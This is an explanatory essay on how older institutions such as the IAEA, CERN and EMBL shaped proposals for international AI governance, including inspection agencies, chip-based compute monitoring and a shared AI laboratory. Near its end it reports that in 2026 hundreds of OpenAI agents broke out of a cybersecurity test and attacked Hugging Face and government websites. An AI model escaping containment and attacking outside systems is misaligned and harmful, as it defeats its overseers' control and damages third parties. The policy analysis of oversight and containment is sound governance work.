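# Which historical precedents shaped the AI governance institutions built from 2023 to 2025

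## What was built, and how to tell whether a precedent shaped it

Between 2023 and 2025 governments set up the first international arrangements aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2023, researchers, company heads and former statesmen had called for new world agencies and cited older ones as precedents. In April the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI. In May the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for a similar International AI Safety Agency. Others wanted a "CERN for AI". In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) counted forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions, some already years old.

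None of the proposed agencies existed at the end of 2025. Governments had by then produced a looser collection of meetings, offices and texts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April–June 2023 | Public figures call for new international AI agencies; in May the G7 opens its "Hiroshima process" on AI. |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 leaders publish a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; 28 countries, China among them, and the European Union sign a declaration. |
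| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. |
| 14 May 2024 | United States and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks. |
| 17 May 2024 | Scientists led by Yoshua Bengio publish the interim version of the report that the Bletchley hosts had commissioned. |
| 21–22 May 2024 | At the Seoul summit ten countries and the European Union agree to link their institutes in a network. |
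| 5 September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention, a binding treaty, for signature. |
| 16 November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. |
| 29 January 2025 | Bengio's group publishes the first full International AI Safety Report. |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France hosts the Paris summit; the United States and Britain decline to sign its statement. |
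| 26 August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a 40-member scientific panel on AI. |

Five older institutions come up repeatedly in the speeches and papers around these events. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of declarations, material accounting and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have jointly funded and governed since 1954. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits scientists to review published climate research, and its member governments then approve the summaries sentence by sentence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in Paris, brings together 38 mostly rich democracies to collect data, compare policies and agree on standards.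 The G7 is an informal group of seven large industrial democracies, with no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and the European Union also attends.

### Three kinds of borrowing

Speakers can easily cite any of these institutions, and "modelled on" can mean at least three things. A new body borrows only a name when speakers invoke the precedent but the body's makers copy neither its tasks nor its rules. It borrows a function when it does the same kind of job as the older body under its own rules. It borrows a procedure when its makers go further and copy the older body's rules on membership, decisions, review or reporting.

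Mandates, drafts and minutes written at the time show whether an institution's founders had a precedent in mind. Recollections from decades later are much weaker evidence. Establishing that a function was borrowed takes both a statement of intent and a match of tasks, since a match alone may only mean that both bodies faced the same need. The best evidence of a borrowed procedure is a copied provision, especially an unusual one. Few drafters would independently arrive at the same formula for dividing costs, so a shared formula is stronger evidence than a shared clause sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, which any treaty may include.

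Staff who worked on both institutions could have passed knowledge of the old rules to the new drafters, but their involvement doesn't show that the drafters used it. A record of alternatives that the makers considered and rejected comes closest to showing that the precedent made a difference, because it gives some idea of what they would otherwise have built. If speakers mention a precedent but none of this evidence turns up, the safest conclusion is that only the name was borrowed.

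### Why speeches are weak evidence

Political scientists have faced the same problem in studying decisions about war. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) examined the 1965 American decision to intervene in Vietnam and asked whether historical analogies shape policy or only help leaders defend it. A president may use an earlier case to judge what sort of situation he faces, how much is at stake and whether an option is likely to work. Or he may decide on other grounds and cite the earlier case to justify his decision. Khong argued that leaders do both, and that three analogies in particular could account for the decision to intervene: the Korean War, the concessions made to Hitler at Munich in 1938, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954.

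Not everyone accepts that analogies influence decisions so strongly. David and Prémont, in *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*, cite observers who regard most analogies as justifications found after the fact. Mumford, in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that since the start of the "War on Terror" politicians have increasingly chosen analogies for their ideological usefulness.

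Public speeches cannot show whether a precedent shaped an institution or was only used to justify it. A minister who planned an AI agency by studying the IAEA would mention the IAEA in a speech, but so would one who wanted an agency for other reasons and needed a respectable comparison. To tell the difference, a historian needs to know what officials argued among themselves before they decided. Khong relied on interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents, but that kind of material is scarce for the AI institutions. Britain, for example, normally opens government files only after twenty years. The remaining evidence is the published mandates and rules, the order of events, the careers of the people involved, and the drafts that have become public.

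### A case with the archives open: the European Molecular Biology Laboratory

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg is a good case for trying the test, because its founders said openly that they wanted a second CERN and historians have since read their letters. At CERN on 10 May 1973, governments signed the agreement creating EMBL. They committed for seven years, with one-off costs of roughly $11 million at 1972 prices. *European Molecular Biology Laboratory*, a 1973 notice in Europhysics News, described the agreement as "modelled on the CERN Convention".

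That is stated intent from the right year, and the treaty texts support it. Clause after clause of the *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (1974), as registered with the United Nations, follows CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971), the revised version in force when the governments signed. In both, each state has one vote on a council and sends at most two delegates. The council elects its chair for a year, with no more than two consecutive re-elections, and appoints the director-general by a two-thirds vote of all member states. Both laboratories must ensure that their results are "published or otherwise made generally available".

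The funding clause is the strongest evidence of borrowing. Every three years, both councils set each state's share by a two-thirds vote of all members, based on the state's average net national income at factor cost over the three latest years with statistics. Both also make late joiners pay towards buildings and equipment that earlier members bought. The 1973 notice names the source. Without it, the matching text could mean that both sets of drafters drew on a third treaty.

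The differences matter as much for the verdict. CERN's convention bars work for military requirements, and the drafters of the biology agreement put no such ban among the laboratory's purposes. CERN's members may choose which research programmes to join and pay for, an option that the biologists' treaty lacks. Governments also kept a tighter hold on the new laboratory's spending:

- CERN's council adopts its budget by two-thirds of the states voting. At EMBL the same majority is not enough by itself: the states in favour must also supply two-thirds of the contributions, or else all but one of the states voting must agree.
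- CERN's council can set a minimum period of participation in a programme, and a spending limit for it, by two-thirds of all members. EMBL's council needs a unanimous vote of the states present.

So the drafters copied the frame of the institution and rewrote the rules that touched their treasuries most closely.

The model also spread through people. Victor Weisskopf, CERN's director-general, hosted planning meetings in Geneva in March and June 1963, inviting scientists from a list that the British biologist John Kendrew had drawn up, according to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). EMBO is the scientists' society that grew out of those meetings in 1964. According to CERN's *Fifty years of EMBO*, government delegates met at CERN in 1967 and 1969 to arrange public funding for the society and to discuss a possible laboratory. Kendrew later became the laboratory's first director-general.

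The story of EMBO's founding shows why accounts written in hindsight need checking. A history of EMBO published in 1981 traced the idea to a conversation at CERN in December 1962, in which the physicist Leo Szilard proposed a biology laboratory modelled on CERN to Weisskopf, Kendrew and James Watson. EMBO's *The meeting at CERN* corrects this account. Szilard had already returned to Washington by then, and a letter from that month suggests that Weisskopf had been thinking about a biology laboratory beside CERN before Szilard reached Geneva. Watson remembered wanting a European version of Cold Spring Harbor, the American research centre where biologists gathered to talk, so CERN was not the only model the founders had in mind.

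There was also a plan that didn't involve a laboratory. When the scientists met at Ravello, Italy, in September 1963, they discussed only the laboratory until the geneticist Conrad Waddington suggested courses, meetings and research grants. Kendrew recalled, in an interview republished by EMBL (2017), that this proved politically "much easier than the Lab". The courses and fellowships came first, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, and the laboratory opened about a decade later.

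Francesco Cassata, a historian at the University of Genoa, has studied Kendrew's correspondence and the archives of several governments. In an interview with EMBO (2024), he described CERN as a symbolic, diplomatic and political resource for the biologists, who still had to prove their field's worth to traditional biology departments. For years their working title for the laboratory was CERB, an echo of CERN. But he rejected the idea that they built a replica. They ended up with a three-part division that CERN does not have: a society of scientists makes proposals, a conference of governments funds its activities, and the laboratory is separate, with its own treaty.

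On this evidence, the laboratory borrowed CERN's function, which was shared fundamental research that national institutes could not easily do alone. It also borrowed much of CERN's procedure, including the voting rules and the contribution formula, though the working title was dropped. The biologists designed the wider system around the laboratory themselves. The analogy served both purposes Khong describes, giving the founders a design and helping them win support for it.

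### The menu in 2023

Two catalogues from 2023 come close to a full list of the options governments had, which helps in judging which ones they passed over. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) describes four possible bodies. Several of its eleven contributors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would oversee, and another, Bengio, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report. A later review by Maas and Villalobos sorted the literature into seven models with thirty-five commonly cited precedents.

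The table sets the two lists side by side. The examples of joint research and benefit distribution come from Ho and colleagues. The last column gives the counterpart with the most similar function, though the similarity may be slight.

| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Precedents often cited | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues | Nearest thing built by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC; its counterpart for biodiversity | Commission on Frontier AI | International AI Safety Report; UN panel |
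| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | OECD, G7, G20 | Advanced AI Governance Organization | AI summits; G7 code |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | World Trade Organization; International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Council of Europe convention |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA; arms control treaties | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | None |
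| Stabilisation and emergency response | Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 | None | United States–China talks |
| International joint research | CERN; the ITER fusion project | AI Safety Project | Joint testing by AI safety institutes |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, which funds vaccines; the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative | No intergovernmental body |

Ho and colleagues had reservations about all four institutions. They thought a scientific commission would be worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that one with broad political membership could reach agreement on such a new subject, and suggested that less formal advisory panels might keep up better. They feared that the governance organisation would be slow to set standards and that states would have little reason to join. The research project might fail to get access to companies' models, or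 might draw safety researchers away from where the models are built. The collaborative, which would spread advanced AI to countries without it, could also spread dangerous capabilities.

Maas and Villalobos also warned that proposals that draw on organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how far states have since come to prefer extending existing bodies and rules over founding new ones. Their review includes an example of a precedent that was announced but not carried through to the resulting institution. In 2018 France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, but the plan led instead to the Global Partnership on AI, whose expert working groups wrote reports on topics such as responsible AI.

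Neither catalogue has an entry for AI safety institutes, because both focused on international bodies. Maas and Villalobos expressly excluded national institutions. The closest Ho and colleagues came was a passing remark that Britain's proposed Foundation Model Taskforce might grow into a multilateral research effort, or even build frontier systems. Four months later, the British government turned the taskforce into a national testing institute, and other governments began to set up their own.

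## An inspection agency on the model of the IAEA

The best-known proposal of 2023 was for an inspection agency, and it owed much of its fame to a short post by three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May, they wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a system and how they secured it.

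The three also suggested that companies first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries then implement it. They thought tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme practicable. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

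UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on 12 June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In October, just before the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and other researchers called for a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train any model and set up a compliance commission with a role like the IAEA's (PRWeb, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, 2023). Neither statement amounted to a design for such a body. Belfield (2024) complained in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that critics had attacked the idea before anyone had made a substantive case for it, and tried to make that case.

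### How the IAEA came about

The United States first proposed an agency much stronger than the IAEA. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, offered to place nuclear technology under an international authority that would control the raw materials and run every dangerous activity itself. America would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto, so the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure at length. One group of scholars blames the early Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another concludes that the Soviet Union saw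 the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent.

President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The nuclear powers would deposit fissile material with a new agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Governments agreed on the agency's statute in 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Under its central bargain, a country that wanted the agency's help with reactors or fuel had to let inspectors check how it used them. Countries that didn't ask for help had no obligation to accept inspections. Eisenhower's proposed fuel bank barely operated, because supplier countries preferred to deal with their customers directly.

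The 1961 safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Over the next seven years, the agency's board extended them to larger reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. Safeguards became much broader under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, wherever it came from. The five recognised nuclear powers did not promise to accept inspections, though each later opened some civilian sites voluntarily.

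Under these comprehensive safeguards, a government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, keeps accounts, and reports what enters and leaves each site. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They look for a shortfall of roughly the amount someone would need for a first bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

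Iraq exposed a large gap in the system. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme, parts of it at a complex they had been visiting for years to check the material that Iraq declared. In response, the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, under which a government also reports on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work. Each country decides whether to sign.

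If inspectors find a violation, the matter goes to a board of 35 governments. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership fills the other 22 by election for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. The board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The agency's own penalties are limited to withdrawing its help and suspending a member's privileges.

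The IAEA therefore lacks several of the powers that OpenAI's leaders wanted to borrow from it:

| Power requested in May 2023 | What the IAEA can do |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Inspect nuclear material and sites, under an agreement with each country |
| Require audits | Require accounts of nuclear material from governments and check them |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Publish standards and send review teams to countries that invite them; it can insist only in projects that it assists |
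| Restrict deployment | Nothing comparable: national regulators license reactors |
| Restrict levels of security | Publish guidance, which governments apply |

An AI agency with all the powers on OpenAI's list would have had much more authority than the IAEA. The lower half of the list describes a national nuclear regulator, or the authority that Baruch proposed but failed to get. Belfield also sometimes blurs the distinction between safeguards and safety work, comparing common methods for testing AI models to IAEA "safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". IAEA safeguards check for diversion to weapons, while the agency's safety work is separate and mostly advisory.

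### Certifying countries and banning systems

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a rival design, an organisation that would certify countries rather than firms or AI projects. Its staff would check whether a country's rules and regulators met an international standard, and the national regulator would deal with the developers. The approach came from civil aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The task force has no founding treaty. Its members assess one another's laws and publish lists of countries that fall short, and banks then treat business from those countries with more suspicion. For AI, the pressure would come from trade. Countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

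Belfield regards certification and inspection as points on a spectrum, since an agency might do some of each. He notes that the aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies operate without a non-proliferation treaty. Certification would be easier for governments to accept, because foreign officials would not need to enter a laboratory or see a model. But it relies on the national regulator, so it would be of little use if the government itself were running the dangerous project or protecting the company that was.

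A treaty can also ban something outright, with or without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspection system, and Wasil and colleagues recount how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under it until defectors revealed the programme. The drafters of the later Chemical Weapons Convention paired their ban with an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), modelled on the IAEA. So diplomats had already copied the agency once, for a technology whose ingredients also have everyday industrial uses. They also improved on the model by allowing the OPCW to start a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator within 12 hours of giving notice.

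The IAEA began with inspectors and no general ban, and operated that way for more than a decade. Much of the recent campaigning on AI has instead started with a ban. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted that the signatories had not said what the lines should be, and judged that American opposition made concrete results unlikely. Robust enforcement would require someone to check compliance, so the campaigners had only postponed the question of an inspection agency.

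### The case against, and Belfield's replies

Many critics begin by pointing out that there is no agreement on the danger AI poses. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, argues that the use of atomic bombs in the Second World War made the threat obvious to everyone, while experts still dispute whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe. Belfield replies that the leading governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security. Where they remain unsure, he expects evidence from tests of new models to settle the matter.

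The nuclear record supports the critics less than it seems to. Governments have rarely been as frightened of a technology as they were in 1946, and the Baruch Plan failed anyway. The IAEA was founded eleven years later, and it came with an offer of reactors. Belfield's hope that testing would bring governments together has not held up well either. Governments had far more test results by September 2026 than in 2023, but they still did not share a view of the danger. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing a coordinated slowdown, while President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*.

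Other critics criticise the IAEA itself. A June 2023 commentary on the website of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that if the alarmists are right about AI and the world tries an IAEA-style solution, "we're already doomed". Sceptics usually have Iran in mind, a case that shows both the agency's strengths and its weaknesses.

An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then established that Iran had broken its obligations, and the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. Years of sanctions and talks led to a deal in 2015, in which Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran kept to the terms for a while, as the agency's reports confirmed, then began to drop them as American sanctions tightened.

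The IAEA's difficulties in Iran have since grown. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites. In the preceding days Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had repeatedly said he could not be sure the enrichment programme was entirely peaceful, and Iran accused him of giving Israel an excuse. The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) also reports that, nearly a year later, he thought almost half of Iran's uranium stockpile was probably still at an underground site in Isfahan. The agency is supposed to account for this material, but its head was not certain where it was.

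IAEA inspectors found a mismatch in North Korea's plutonium accounts in 1992, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council the next year. North Korea still left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The chemical weapons inspectorate has also had trouble enforcing compliance. According to Wasil, it suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

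Belfield answers that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting non-compliance. His only source for what most assessments find is the review by Maas and Villalobos, but he has a fair case on detection, at least since the reforms of the 1990s. His reply does not address enforcement, which is what failed with Iran and North Korea. Wasil seems about right to conclude that such an agency can give governments information they trust, and that what happens next depends on the great powers.

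That dependence would be a bigger problem for AI because inspections would fall mainly on the United States and China, which are home to most of the companies building frontier AI and hold vetoes in the Security Council. NPT safeguards fall mainly on countries that have renounced the bomb. An AI agency that exempted the leading countries, as the NPT does, would have very little to inspect. The two nuclear superpowers did eventually agree to inspect each other's arsenals under the START treaties, but they did so without an international agency, and Russia halted the inspections in August 2022.

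### Can inspectors count chips?

The hardest objection to answer is probably that AI is software, whereas IAEA safeguards depend on nuclear material being scarce, measurable and indispensable. Hatz finds this contrast throughout the literature she reviewed, along with complaints that AI changes too fast for institutions to keep up and that private firms rather than governments control it.

Belfield accepts this point for finished models but not for training them. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which few companies can make. He counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list, but only one to three for many steps in the chip supply chain. He expects that an agency would need to watch only five to ten companies.

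A rough calculation supports him on scale. Belfield works with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which an American executive order had set in 2023 (President Trump revoked it in 2025). An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip when Belfield was writing, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice training might use 40 per cent of that. So:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip, or about 2.9 million days;
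- to finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 chips;
- at 1.4 kilowatts each, with cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts.

Frontier AI training is at least as physically visible as a nuclear weapons programme. The data centres it needs are hard to hide, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium would fit in a coffee mug. In the projection Belfield uses, the largest training runs could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power by 2030.

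The comparison is much weaker in other respects. The same chip can train a dangerous model or recommend films, so inspectors would have to learn what the chips in a data centre were doing, as well as confirm that they were there. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of anyone's work. He would combine such checks with usage reports, a registry of chips and random audits. This looks more like monitoring an enrichment plant than weighing uranium, and Belfield compares training to enrichment by centrifuge.

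A computing threshold also goes out of date, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls as developers find more efficient methods. A limit that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is more stable, since physics limits how far better engineering can reduce it. Belfield acknowledges that his scheme would be much less useful if algorithms improved a great deal, companies learned to spread training across many sites, or larger models stopped performing better than smaller ones.

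The IAEA's safeguards are designed to detect diverted plutonium by finding a gap in the accounts. This method would not detect the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because copying them leaves the original in place. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, whose work on governing computing power is among the most detailed, see no nuclear parallel for the release of weights. They also note that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. They therefore borrow the logic of controlling inputs but do not recommend the IAEA's system as a whole.

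So the premise holds only for training. With cooperation from the countries concerned, inspectors could probably find and monitor very large training runs, and for a few years that might cover most of the systems that worry governments. But they could not use chip accounting to find out where a finished model had gone or what its users were doing with it.

To win that cooperation, Belfield proposes copying the bargain of 1957, with chips in place of reactors. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This is a more valuable incentive than Eisenhower's fuel bank. But the United States and its allies dominate the supply and already restrict sales to China, so Beijing might reasonably see the offer as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. Several scholars in Hatz's review raise this worry about any scheme that locks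 in one side's lead.

### The UN's answer in 2024

Guterres referred the question to a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which he appointed in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. According to PRWeb, several of them signed that month's letter in favour of an IAEA-like commission.

The UN advisory body considered an agency modelled on the IAEA, but its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), declined to recommend one for the time being. The report said that governments might need an institution with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Meanwhile, it proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

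### New calls in 2026

OpenAI returned to the comparison in May 2026, as President Trump arrived in China for talks with Xi Jinping. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said it would support an American-led AI body that included China and could resemble the IAEA. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.* reports that he proposed building it by linking the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre with other countries' safety institutes. The body he described would set global safety standards, but the article does not mention the inspections, audits and limits on deployment that OpenAI's leaders had requested three years earlier.

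In September OpenAI repeated the request without the comparison to the IAEA. According to *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), it asked Washington to work through existing bodies and with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI, including for systems that improve themselves. The request kept only standard-setting, the least intrusive part of the 1957 IAEA model.

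The IAEA's own head, Grossi, also doubted the analogy. As a candidate for UN secretary-general, he said in a July debate that the "diffuse way in which models are developed" made an IAEA for AI difficult. He preferred a collaborative platform for agreeing on rules, as Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race* reports. His description seems at odds with Belfield's five to ten companies, but both can be true, since a few firms train the largest models while many people modify and run smaller or openly released ones.

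After a series of accidents that summer, the campaigners could point to a more concrete danger. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Other models reached government websites. Companies at first responded by calling for better defences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) describes an open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other firms.

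On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, led by Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked instead for an international oversight body. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would write containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, eventually open to the public. Developers would at first keep frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. Six companies had recently made voluntary commitments at the White House, but the signatories argued that such commitments were not enough.

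The scientists' proposed registry fits the summer's events better than an inspectorate for chips would have. The agents escaped from tests that a well-known company was running on its own models. Nobody had hidden a data centre, and a perfect count of the company's hardware would have shown nothing wrong. The closest nuclear counterpart is the IAEA's work on accidents. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and the agency runs an emergency centre to pass on the warnings. Wasil suggested in 2024 that an AI body could do a similar job. The scientists may still have thought of a registry on their own.

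Experts and officials still disagreed about the danger after the incidents. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the signatories themselves describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". The signatories also said that stronger barriers could have prevented them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent failures were mainly engineering problems. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said a few days earlier that the EU's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems. Guterres disagreed, and in November he asked governments to agree by the following year on a framework with independent monitoring, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței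 artificiale*.

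## A shared laboratory on the model of CERN

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to build some AI systems themselves in a shared laboratory, whereas an inspection agency would check systems that others had built. Some want a closed, heavily guarded site where researchers would take the last steps towards very advanced AI. Others want Europe to pool computers and talent so that it can build trustworthy AI and compete with American companies.

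### How CERN works

When twelve European governments founded CERN, the continent's best physicists were leaving for the United States, according to Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. No European country alone could match the American or Soviet laboratories.

Each member government sends a scientific delegate and a political one to CERN's council. Members pay according to national income, and the laboratory publishes its results and does no military work. Members share machines that none of them could easily afford alone, such as the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French–Swiss border. Most of the scientists who use these machines work for universities in their home countries.

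These features support one another. A government will pay for a machine in another country if its own scientists can use it and read all its results. Since the laboratory does no weapons work and keeps no secrets, members needn't worry that a neighbour is gaining an advantage. Members also give up little by publishing, because nobody can build a collider from a physics paper. Companies have no reason to build a rival machine, since there is no market for particle collisions. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory showed that much of this arrangement could work in another science, but AI is a harder case.

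### A closed laboratory for the last steps

In April 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth described a closed laboratory, which he called "the Island", in a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Anyone trying to build AI far more capable than people would have to work in this highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. All other attempts would be illegal, and companies could sell a system only once its makers had proved it safe. Hogarth cited CERN as evidence that governments can take the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. Soon after the essay appeared, the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

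Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has repeatedly suggested something similar. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other leading company agreed to one. He said he thought he would. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Hassabis said he had always hoped that, as human-level AI came close, the world's best researchers would join an "international CERN equivalent" and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to decide what the technology was for.

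Wright remarked that this was easy to say, since nobody expects all the competitors to agree. But Hassabis had named the same obstacle himself, saying that a pause would be useless unless the whole world accepted at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

Miles Brundage, a former senior policy adviser at OpenAI, thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed proposal that addresses doubts about feasibility and gives companies and countries a reason to join. When someone asked him after a lecture at Berkeley why the idea was controversial, he talked about the interests it might threaten, but in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* he called that the wrong answer. He described the idea as having a low "policy readiness level". Supporters had not settled which countries would belong, how they would make decisions,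 whether the project would replace the AI companies or work beside them, or how anyone would sell what it invented.

He therefore sketched a version of his own, in which a growing coalition of companies and countries would take four steps:

1. Build chips and data centres secure enough to protect a model's weights from even the most capable thieves.
2. Pool safety research, have rival companies test one another's models for faults, and agree on how much risk is acceptable.
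3. Combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to develop AI well beyond human ability.
4. Distribute the benefits around the world, partly by giving people access to weaker versions of the system.

The partners would secure their most advanced methods before pooling them, because otherwise a single theft could give all of those methods to someone reckless. Brundage observes that today's big AI data centres are insecure and the secure ones are small. He also argues that one project with a long lead could slow down when it ran into safety problems, which closely matched competitors cannot easily do. Companies might join because the alternative could be much harsher regulation, or nationalisation.

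Brundage's sketch leaves large gaps on military use and commercialisation. He would prefer a civilian project but calls military use one of the hardest questions and considers allowing some defensive work. He jokingly leaves it as an exercise for the reader to work out how the partners would commercialise their inventions. CERN's founders had a clear rule on military work and little need for one on sharing profits.

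### A European laboratory

By July 2024, the European version had the support of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive). *Europe's Choice* (2024), her programme for a second term, included a European AI Research Council. The council would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to Lewis Silkin's *Ursula von der Leyen sets priorities for new EU presidential term* (2024).

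*CERN for AI*, published the same year by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed an institution with a budget of €35 billion over three years, a single hub for researchers and one to five separate computing sites. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, estimated that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". That was roughly ten times the scale of the EU's existing programme of "AI factories", which are smaller computing centres for researchers and young companies.

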